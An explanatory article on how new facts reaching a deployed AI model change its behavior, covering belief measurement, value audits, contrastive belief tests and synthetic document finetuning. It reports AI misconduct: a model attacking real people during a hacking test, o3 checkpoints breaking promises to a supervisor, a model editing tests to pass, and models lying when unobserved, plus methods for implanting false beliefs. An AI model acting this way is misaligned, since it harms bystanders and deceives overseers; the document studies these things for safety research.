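# How New Factual Beliefs Change the Behavior of Deployed AI Models

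## What does it mean for a model's behavior to change because its beliefs changed?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and businesses use them to answer customers, write software and give medical information. A model's behavior depends partly on dispositions it acquired in training and partly on the facts it works from. If the facts change, its behavior may change even though its dispositions stay the same.

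A model's long-term knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers set most of these during pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. They then adjust the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of data. The model's only other source of information is its context, which is all the text available to it when it answers. This includes the conversation so far, any documents, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business places before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context window, which holds this text, to a "working memory".

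Outside facts enter the context in several ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a document collection when a question arrives and adds the results to the context. Persistent memory saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that plans and carries out multi-step tasks "with little to no human oversight". Agents use tools such as web search or a file editor, so they open pages and files that nobody chose beforehand.

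In this research, a *belief* is a claim that a model treats as true in its answers and actions. Using the word does not imply anything about consciousness. A *stated belief* is what the model says when asked about the claim, which can differ from how it acts. A *value* is a stable preference for some outcomes or kinds of conduct over others, given the facts. *Behavioral drift* is a change in a deployed system's behavior from what testers recorded before release.

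Drift is not in itself a fault. Suppose a pharmacy chain's assistant recommends a common blood-pressure tablet, then retrieves a notice that the manufacturer has recalled it. The assistant should immediately stop recommending the tablet. It still prefers to keep patients safe and would answer a questionnaire about its principles as it did before, but that preference now calls for different advice. Giving the same answers it gave in testing would be dangerous. If the notice were forged, the same change of advice would be a mistake, and nobody could tell the two cases apart without checking the notice.

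### Do language models have beliefs at all?

One objection to talking about a model's beliefs is that language models have only loose, belief-like tendencies, which come and go with the wording of the question. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence for this. The researchers trained a model on generated documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. It is hard to say what that model believes about gravity, because it used the false law to solve physics problems but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it.

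Slocum and colleagues treat belief in such cases as a matter of degree. Their measure, belief depth, tests whether the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it, maintains the claim when challenged, and represents the claim internally the way it represents known truths. The gravity model would do well on some of these tests and badly on others, so it seems fair to say that it partly believes the claim.

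The interpretationist view in philosophy offers a different defense. It holds that a system has beliefs if assuming that it has them, and acts rationally on them, predicts its actions well enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this with three kinds of problem that have an unknown yes-or-no answer: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and whether one condition in a social science experiment produced a higher result than another. They gave a language model 16 different prompts for each of 500 cases of each kind. Some prompts asked how likely the answer was to be yes. Others asked for a decision, offered a bet at stated odds, or stated how bad each kind of error would be.

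Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision *a* they assumed:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The number α sets how readily the model answers yes to that prompt, and β sets how sharply its choice responds to the belief. The most important condition is that β is positive, so a higher *z* always makes the matching action more likely. This means *z* has to behave like a degree of belief and cannot be an arbitrary code for the model's actions.

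They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put the held-out answers in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time and explained roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. With the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse. They were also prone to framing effects and often needed more confidence before acting when the prompt presented the same choice as a bet.

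The "loose tendencies" objection is serious for small models but weaker for the strongest ones, at least for single decisions about a yes-or-no question. We don't yet know whether the result holds for an agent that works for hours. Smolin and Wilder also concede that a skeptic could accept every number and still deny that the models believe anything. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but warn that the experimental techniques for measuring them may not give accurate results. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a stricter standard, with four criteria that something inside the model must meet to count as a belief. They allow that language models may contain nothing that meets them.

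The behavioral definition of belief is enough for most purposes in the study of behavioral drift. It lets a tester predict what a system will do in a new situation and compare two copies that received different facts. It cannot establish the reason for the behavior, because a model that has learned a claim and a model that is playing along with it can give the same answers. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) also define belief by behavior in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. For facts about a model's own situation, however, they do not claim that the model believes them, because they could measure only whether its behavior changed.

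"The model believes the tablet is safe" may describe the weights, and so every conversation, or it may describe only one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning that preceded them. Whether a belief holds across conversations or in only one depends a good deal on how the model acquired the fact.

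### Three routes into a deployed system

| Route | Who controls it | How long it lasts | Does the version number change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | The developer, the business that runs the system, the user, and whoever writes the documents it opens | Until the text leaves the context, though memory or retrieval can bring it back | No |
| Further training | Whoever can train the weights | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Usually, if the developer labels each release |
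| Direct edit to the weights | Whoever holds a copy of the weights | Until someone reverses the edit or replaces the model | Only if the holder changes it |

More people can change a model's beliefs through text in its context than through any other route. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogs 48 ways of changing a trained model and groups prompting and retrieval as methods that leave the weights unchanged. A remark typed into a chat disappears when the session ends, while a system prompt or a maintained document collection can last as long as the product. Mistakes introduced through context are comparatively easy to correct. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that an operator who finds a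 harmful document in the collection can delete it.

The same essay argues that, as long as the weights stay frozen, an evaluation remains valid until the next update. That is true of the model, but an evaluation of the whole product may not stay valid that long. The product is what the *Singapore Consensus* would call an AI system, meaning one or more models together with the interfaces, filters and other components around them. The pharmacy assistant changed its advice overnight, although only its folder of notices had been updated.

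Further training writes the fact into the weights. A business might fine-tune a model on its own records, or a researcher might use synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which means training on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Anyone can further train an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. Version numbers are a fairly good guide to whether the weights have changed when the developer is strict about them. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID never change, and an updated model gets a new ID. The exception is that some older Claude models have short aliases that point to the most recent dated snapshot, so a customer who uses an alias can receive new weights without changing any code.

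Some products' weights change too often for yearly or monthly tests to track. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company trains Composer, its coding model, on user interactions and produces a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) every five hours. If this continues around the clock, it produces more than 30 checkpoints a week.

Direct editing, or knowledge editing, skips ordinary training. The editor calculates a change to selected weights that replaces one association with another, such as changing the standard temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. This takes very little computing power. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI use a threshold of one-third of the original training compute for modified models, and Afdideh and colleagues cite an argument by Hacker and Holweg that such a threshold may miss edits that substantially alter behavior.

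Changes to the weights are also harder to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A developer who kept the old weights can restore them, but the model then loses whatever else it has learned since.

### Four changes that look alike

A manager who knows only that the pharmacy assistant has stopped recommending the tablet can't tell why. A new belief would explain the change, but so would a changed value, obedience to an instruction, or damage to the model.

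If a new belief caused the change in behavior, it should also affect other tasks where the recall matters. The assistant should leave the tablet off a reorder list and raise its estimate of this week's returns, even though neither request mentions a recall. Slocum and colleagues tested for this kind of spread by training a model to accept the false cake temperature, then asking it to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. A belief should also respond to evidence, so the assistant should return to its old advice if it sees a credible notice that the manufacturer has withdrawn the recall.

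A changed value produces different evidence from a changed belief. Suppose someone fine-tuned the assistant on sales records, and it now steers customers toward whatever earns the chain most. It stopped recommending the tablet because the tablet is cheap. We can test for this by giving the old and new copies the same facts, including a plain statement that the tablet is safe and in stock. If the new copy still avoids the tablet, and also avoids other cheap drugs that haven't been in the news, then missing information is a poor explanation. But the test can mislead if the model holds on to a false belief despite being corrected. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents often held on to false claims through four turns of hostile debate, and a model like that might disregard the statement that the tablet is safe. The other drugs therefore provide better evidence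 of a changed value, because a false belief about one tablet wouldn't explain why the model avoids them too.

Obedience is the hardest of the four to separate from belief. A retrieved page may contain the line "do not recommend this tablet", or the system prompt may tell the assistant to answer as though a recall were in force. The manager can remove the command, keep the factual material, and check whether the advice reverts. The manager can also ask the assistant for its source. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in a labeled field of the system prompt of the original Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. When the model went along with those facts, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. Challenging the claim also helps, since models in experiments by Slocum and colleagues often gave up a false claim in debate if they had it only from a prompt.

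Training can make the first of these clues unreliable. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded a model for acting on the supplied fact without mentioning where it came from, and they acknowledge that this may have taught it to leave out the source without making it believe the fact any more than before. So they also used a tool that translates the model's intermediate activity into words, and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were frequent when the original model processed a false fact and rare when the trained model did. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the trained model believed the fact rather than merely complying.

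Damage shows up as errors that have no logical connection to the new fact. After clumsy fine-tuning on recall notices, the assistant might get the doses of unrelated drugs wrong, or treat an invented drug as a real one. Sutradhar and Roger checked for the second kind of failure by asking models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional entities was real. Models they trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the two apart. But every version scored within noise of the original on three standard capability tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

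One round of training can also produce several of these changes together. Before looking for any of them, the manager should rule out random variation and changes to the systems around the model, such as the router that directs requests and the classifiers that screen them. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at the setting that minimizes randomness, so one changed answer is weak evidence without repeated runs. Anthropic also names updates to the surrounding systems as the most likely cause when a model with a stable ID starts to behave differently.

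## Why can an audit of values miss the change?

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has a standard model of how beliefs and values combine to produce an action. The agent gives each possible state of the world *s* a probability *P*(*s*). It also gives each action *a* in each state a utility *U*(*a*, *s*), a number for how good the result would be. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility:

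EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) · *U*(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*

The probabilities represent the agent's beliefs, and the utilities represent its values. A language model doesn't necessarily calculate such a sum, but the formula shows how a new fact can change what an agent does without changing its values.

Consider an AI agent that pays a company's invoices. Approving a genuine invoice is worth 1, approving a fraudulent one is worth −20, and holding the invoice for a human to check is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the invoice is fraudulent, then:

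EU(approve) = (1 − *p*) · 1 + *p* · (−20) = 1 − 21*p*

The agent should approve whenever *p*, the probability of fraud, is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8 percent. Suppose an invoice arrives from an unfamiliar supplier and the agent puts the chance of fraud at 10 percent. Approving has an expected utility of −1.1, so the agent holds the invoice. It then retrieves a notice that the finance department has verified this supplier, and its estimate falls to 2 percent. The expected utility of approving rises to 0.58, so the agent pays. The agent still counts a fraudulent payment as 20 times as bad as a genuine payment is good.

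The size of a change in belief is a poor guide to its effect on behavior. The agent would still hold the invoice if its estimate of the chance of fraud fell from 60 percent to 10 percent, but it would pay if the estimate fell from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. A larger potential loss lowers the threshold. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 20, the agent should pay only if the chance of fraud is below about 0.1 percent, so its decision may depend on the difference between two very small probabilities.

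### What value audits hold fixed

Suppose an auditor tests the payment agent's values before and after it reads the notice. The auditor asks in a questionnaire whether it is acceptable to pay an invoice that is probably fraudulent, and the agent says no both times. In a written dilemma where the chance of fraud is given as 10 percent, the agent holds the invoice both times. A staged scenario uses an invented supplier that the notice doesn't mention, so the agent behaves the same way both times. The auditor correctly concludes that the agent's values haven't changed, but the agent now pays a supplier whose invoices it held before it read the notice.

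Questionnaires and dilemmas are useful tests of values because the auditor supplies the facts, so differences in knowledge aren't mistaken for differences in principle. But this also means they don't test the agent's own beliefs about the world. A staged scenario with the real supplier would have caught the change. However, the auditor would have had to know which supplier to use, and a deployed agent may pick up thousands of facts in a week.

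*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) audits models' values with almost 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. One prompt in each pair asks a model to explain why it believes one side of a dispute, and the other asks why it believes the opposite. A second language model rates how well the two answers agree, from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement), and the average is converted to a score from 0 to 100. A model scores well if it condemns sweatshops in reply to both prompts, or if it refuses to answer both. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and GPT-4o scored 25.

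This score measures whether a model's stance is consistent, whatever the stance is. Suppose a model reads convincing evidence that garment workers who lose factory jobs end up in more dangerous work, and it switches from condemning the factories to defending them in reply to both prompts. Its score would not change. Gupta and colleagues designed the benchmark this way so that two models with opposite opinions could both do well, which is sensible for comparing models, and they acknowledge that a model can score high with values that many people find undesirable.

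New text can also disturb the consistency that the benchmark does measure. GPT-4.1 scored 23, but a version with web search scored 11, possibly because its searches turned up material for whichever side the prompt favored. Whatever the cause, the first score would have been a misleading guide to the version with search.

A model's belief about whether someone is testing it is another such variable, because a model that expects a penalty for lying may tell the truth only to avoid the penalty. If it later decides that nobody is checking, it may start to lie, even though its values have not changed since the test.

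### One record of behavior, many explanations

An auditor might instead watch what the agent does and work backward to its beliefs and values. The trouble is that probabilities and utilities affect a choice only through their product. Compare the payment agent with a second agent that ignored the notice but cares much less about fraud:

| | Chance of fraud | Value of a genuine payment | Loss from a fraudulent payment | Expected utility of approving |
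|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief changed | 2% | 1 | 20 | 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 |
| Values changed | 10% | 1.09 | 4 | 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 |

Both agents approve the invoice by the same margin. The same construction works for any number of states. If an agent has different probabilities *Q*(*s*), none of them zero, and new utilities *V*(*a*, *s*) = *P*(*s*) · *U*(*a*, *s*) / *Q*(*s*), then *Q* times *V* equals *P* times *U* in every state. The agent therefore ranks every action exactly as the old one did.

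More evidence doesn't necessarily help the manager tell the two agents apart. If a bank report divides both agents' odds of fraud by five, their choices still match, because the same factor applies to both calculations. Withdrawing the notice would show the manager the difference, since only one agent relied on it. That agent would go back to holding the invoice, while the other would keep paying because it has become careless about fraud.

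Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, where the value of an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs. As long as some form of state-dependent utility is possible, a person's choices fit more than one set of probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms don't rule out every form, so his 1954 theory doesn't recover a person's probabilities from choices alone, although it seemed to. The problem matters in medicine, where many people think a decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities, which is impossible unless someone can separate probabilities from utilities.

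The economist Drèze illustrates the problem with a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. There may be no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that brings down the mast. A decision theorist could offer the sailor any number of bets on these states and still not learn how likely the sailor thinks each one is. The theorist needs to observe choices that change the probabilities but not the utilities. Taking on a volunteer crew makes losing the mast less likely if the storm comes. Waiting for tomorrow's forecast changes the estimated chance of a storm. The theorist can separate probabilities from utilities by combining the sailor's choices about the crew with those about the forecast.

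The solution requires as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states, and Drèze concedes that these won't be available in many situations, perhaps most. It also relies on the weather office for the probability of each forecast, so that the theorist has at least one number that doesn't depend on the sailor's opinion.

An auditor can apply the same idea to the payment agent by telling it that 3 percent of the invoices in a batch are fraudulent, then repeating the test at higher rates until the agent stops approving invoices. An agent with the original values will stop at about 4.8 percent, while the careless agent in the table will continue until about 21 percent. But the method works only if the agent uses the stated rate, and an agent with a persistent false belief may not.

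The analysis so far assumes that the agent chooses rationally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The agent's policy π specifies what the agent does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

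They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is almost trivial, because one can always choose a planner that produces the policy no matter what the reward is. The payment agent's record therefore fits an agent that wants nothing and approves invoices by reflex. It also fits an agent that wants whatever it does at each moment, and one that wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong.

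Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, favors these absurd-sounding accounts over realistic ones. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The absurd accounts are nearly as short as a description of the policy can be, while a realistic account of the agent's biases is longer. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so an account with exactly the wrong values is about as simple as the right one. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Still, it is hard to escape the basic point that an observer must assume something about how rational an agent is to infer what it wants, and that the observations alone can't justify that assumption.

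The assumption mattered in practice in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model attempted a supply-chain attack against real people who had no part in the exercise. Such an attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Either a false belief that the people were simulated or a lack of concern for them would explain the model's behavior.

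Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated replications of the test and found evidence for both explanations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This makes an honest mistake less plausible as a full explanation, although a model's stated belief can differ from the one it acts on. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. That seems right, because a model that adopts a convenient belief on bad grounds is dangerous whether we call the fault one of belief or of value.

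### Can alignment survive unlimited evidence?

An AI system is aligned if it acts as the people responsible for it intend. If new facts can change a system's actions, there is a simple argument that no system is certain to stay aligned while it keeps learning. A learning system will meet evidence that nobody can list in advance, and some possible body of evidence would lead it to do something terrible. A person who learned that everyone they trusted had been deceiving them might change in ways nobody would have predicted. Designers can't rule out an equivalent change in an AI system unless they stop it from learning.

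The traditional reply draws on David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". Evidence can count for or against a belief because a belief describes the world, but a value is a standard for judging outcomes, so Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives no way to revise it. Suppose a designer writes a fixed value function into a program that scores every possible action and takes the best one. If someone fed the program false evidence, even about what its own values are, it would still score its options with the original function.

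This reply is correct about the value function but does little to reassure us about behavior. A system with a fixed and sincere concern for human welfare might receive evidence that the people around it are aliens in disguise who hold the real humans captive and torment them. Its concern for humans would then lead it to attack the apparent humans and dismiss their protests as part of the trick. The people under attack could not tell this system from one that had stopped caring about humans. The payment agent is a milder case of the same problem.

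Defenders of the fixed value function can divide such cases according to whether the new belief is true. If it is false, the system weighed the evidence badly. Better reasoning should make such errors rarer, and ideally they would become steadily less likely as the system observed more and thought longer. If the belief is true but the designers don't know it, the shocking action may be right, and stopping the system would be a mistake. The two cases look identical from the outside, so a cautious designer might have the system shut down whenever its beliefs become too extreme. But a system doing original research is supposed to reach unexpected conclusions, and it is hard to write a rule that stops delusions without also stopping discoveries.

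Some new facts leave a system's values with nothing to apply to. For example, the system might discover that a deceiver had produced everything it ever observed and that nothing it cared about exists. Doing nothing seems a sensible default in that case, and a designer could perhaps build it in. The alien case is harder because the system's values still apply, and following them would mean doing something drastic.

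A different objection is that language models don't have a separate value function. A developer trains one set of weights on text that mixes claims about the world with judgments about it. People's beliefs and values are mixed together too. Someone who learned their principles from a beloved teacher, and then discovers that the teacher murdered their parents, is likely to reject some of those principles along with the teacher. Gupta and colleagues similarly observe that human values often rest on beliefs. They suggest that a training method that kept a model's beliefs consistent might also make its values more consistent. Such a method would need tools to detect contradictions inside a neural network, which nobody has yet.

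Certain beliefs could be protected from tampering if a model's competence depended on them, because anyone who changed them would also damage its abilities. Similarly, a scientist who came to believe in a flat Earth would probably become a worse scientist. A developer could probably fine-tune a model to oppose abortion on even dates and support it on odd ones. It would be far harder to make a person sincerely do this, because the idea that right and wrong don't depend on the date is connected to so many of the person's other beliefs. It is not yet known whether language models can acquire beliefs that are this closely connected to the rest of their thinking.

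The is-ought reply therefore applies to an agent that someone might build one day, and it is a weak basis for trusting the systems now in use. It is an empirical question which facts change which behavior in those systems, and by how much.

### Changing the belief to find the value

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research address the identification problem by changing a model's beliefs. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave identically, so observation can't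 distinguish them. If both believe that the grader wants something different from the developers, their behavior should diverge.

The researchers used synthetic document finetuning to put each claim about the grader's preference into the model's weights, rather than stating it in the prompt. Many of the claims were implausible, so a model that read them in the prompt might not believe them. A capable model might also recognize the statement as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one transcript, where it wrote the code that the user preferred.

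Most of the experiments used choices of Python style that have no right answer: single or double quotation marks, a list comprehension (which builds a list in one compact expression) or a step-by-step loop, and code that catches errors and carries on or code that stops at once. Four authorities could have preferences about style: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. The documents described what each authority preferred or rewarded. They did not show AI models complying, since a model might simply have imitated that.

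Early versions of the experiment taught the model about one authority at a time and failed because of what Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that a European regulation required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the regulation, so it wrote list comprehensions to please them. Its behavior changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from the size of the change whom it was trying to please.

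Their solution was to set two authorities against each other. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature *f* and a rival authority prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged. The corpora had matching lengths, with about 4,600 documents for each authority. If the model uses *f* more when the grader prefers it, it can't be doing so to please the rival. The measure is the log-odds gap:

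Δ*f* = logit *R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers not-*f*) − logit *R*(*G* prefers not-*f*, *D* prefers *f*)

Here *R* is the share of answers that use the feature, *G* is the grader and *D* is the rival. A positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the rival. Log-odds allow a fair comparison between common and rare features. A rise from 50 to 75 percent triples the odds, and so does a rise from 90 to 96.4 percent, though the second is much smaller in percentage points. A small correction to the rates keeps the gap finite when a feature appears in every answer or in none.

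This is a contrastive test, which compares two copies or runs that differ only in the belief they received. It avoids part of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the tester changes the belief deliberately instead of inferring it from behavior. It still depends on an outside assumption that the documents changed the intended beliefs and nothing else that matters. The natural check would have been to compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts, which Højmark and colleagues did not do.

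#### Testing the method on models with known targets

To check the method's accuracy, the researchers tested it on models whose aims they already knew. They fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader favored them and users didn't than when the reverse was true.

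The results on three more demanding sets of coding tasks were nearly as good, except that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader on all three. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. It named users as its priority in 82 percent of direct questions, while the grader-pleasing version named the grader in 99 percent. It had also moved toward users compared with the original model. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the test is better at comparing how much two models follow the grader than at showing whom a single model ultimately serves. The training that produced these versions may also have been shallow, so they are an imperfect stand-in for a model that acquired its aims over a long training run.

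#### What happened during o3's training

The researchers then applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not describe the behavior of the released o3. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, every style feature and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

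Averaged over all the tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The estimated probability of an increase was essentially 1 in each case. Gaps between the other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little. But the increase was clear on short Python tasks and weak or absent on some others, and the gap between grader and users probably shrank on coding tasks built around an ethical dilemma.

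Because a preference for quotation marks is harmless, the researchers repeated the test with honesty. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others learned the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task that it could complete only with a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke the promise.

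| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An auditor who tested only the late copy that expected a reward for honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91 percent of the time. The other late copy came from the same checkpoint and kept its promise only 13 percent of the time. The auditor's result would have been accurate only for a model with that belief about its grader.

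The gap between the copies is more informative than either copy's rate alone, because the documents themselves drew attention to honesty. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate of broken promises well below its earlier level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty and promises made the model more honest in general. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so nearly all of the difference there comes from the copy that learned that honesty pays.

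In one transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late model wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, and that its answers usually pass or fail on whether the tests pass. It then made the promise, called this deception in its reasoning, and used the tool. The same copies showed the same pattern on a task about falsifying regulatory reports, with a small difference early in training and a large one late. This suggests that the effect was not limited to situations like the first, which closely resembled those described in the documents.

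The later checkpoint mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning, so it might have sided with the grader more often only because it remembered them better. To check this in the style experiments, the researchers repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model recalled the authorities' preferences correctly. The growth in siding with the grader remained, with an estimated probability of at least 0.997, though most of the task sets had very few such answers from the early checkpoint. The growth also remained when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length and when they measured raw percentages instead of log-odds. They have not ruled out that a model responds more to anything that sounds like code review as it becomes a better programmer. They propose testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so.

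All of this evidence comes from a single training run, and each reported rate comes from one fine-tuned copy. When the researchers trained one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates differed by only 4 points. That probably understates the variation, because the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80 percent. Still, a 4-point spread is small compared with a 78-point gap.

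#### Models that learned to cheat

An independent experiment used a model from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding problems with a reward for passing the tests, and the model had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. A model trained this way should respond strongly to its grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues used the same documents as before, which don't mention editing tests. On list comprehensions, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one that had learned to edit tests.

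The same comparison with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, produced a rise from only 2 points to 15. Redwood had the impression that this model absorbed the training less thoroughly, which fits the smaller rise. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have had little relevance to a model from another company. Small gaps are also hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and models that could recite an implanted belief often failed to recall it during a complicated task. A small gap on an unfamiliar model could therefore mean that the model doesn't follow its grader, or only that it didn't recall the belief during the task.

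## When does training on documents make a model act on a claim?

Models that can recite an implanted fact often fail to use it when doing tasks. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) call this one of the biggest hurdles they have faced at Apollo Research. Part of the problem is that some claims are much harder to implant than others. The rest comes from how researchers write the documents and train on them.

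### How synthetic document finetuning works

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) starts with a description of a world in which the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues wrote one for the false claim that financial traders unconsciously place their orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Its several paragraphs include an invented economist who discovered the effect in 2018, an analysis of 14 million trades, and a hedge fund that used the theory to improve its forecasts. The detail makes the claim more believable and answers questions that the claim alone leaves open. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the writer has to decide whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

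A language model then breaks the description into key facts and plans documents that rely on them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one run with 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. The generator wrote between 1 and 10 documents for each idea. The types might include news articles, academic papers and textbooks. Sutradhar and Roger also varied how the documents treated the fact, so that some stated it outright and others mentioned it in passing.

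Models that generate training documents tend to repeat themselves. Højmark and Scheurer found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic data, and now give the generator random names and a list of patterns to avoid. Slocum and colleagues had a model criticize and rewrite each document before training. One round of revision strengthened the resulting belief, but a second round didn't help.

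The last step is next-token training, as in pretraining. A token is a word or a piece of one. For a document with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, training adjusts the weights to reduce:

Loss = −Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), summed over all positions *t*

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that comes next, whether or not the text is true. But a model that has learned the theory of Fibonacci trading predicts a textbook chapter about it better, so training on the chapter pushes the model toward learning the theory.

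In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. The documents for one claim cost about $80 to generate. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a short marker, which they excluded from the loss. The model then learns to associate the claim with the marker and is less likely to mention the claim where it isn't relevant. Without these precautions, a model taught a false history of a drug for the nerve disease ALS may mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy.

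The documents don't have to be convincing. Llama learned from them even though it rated most of them as obviously machine-written. Replacing the fictional experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference, nor did removing every sign of credibility. Agreeing with the original description and stating the claim clearly mattered much more. Belief usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

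When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that used the claim indirectly. Paraphrases seem to be enough to train a model to answer direct questions about a claim, but the model needs training on the claim in many settings before it will use it in a new one.

### Testing whether the belief is deep

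Slocum and colleagues divide belief depth into three parts. The first, *generality*, is whether the model uses the claim in indirectly related tasks. In one test, the model had to repair a trading program that performed badly around certain prices. The request mentioned that small investors seemed to cluster their orders at particular percentages, but it didn't mention Fibonacci. The trained model built the invented theory into its code and cited the nonexistent economist's research as the foundation.

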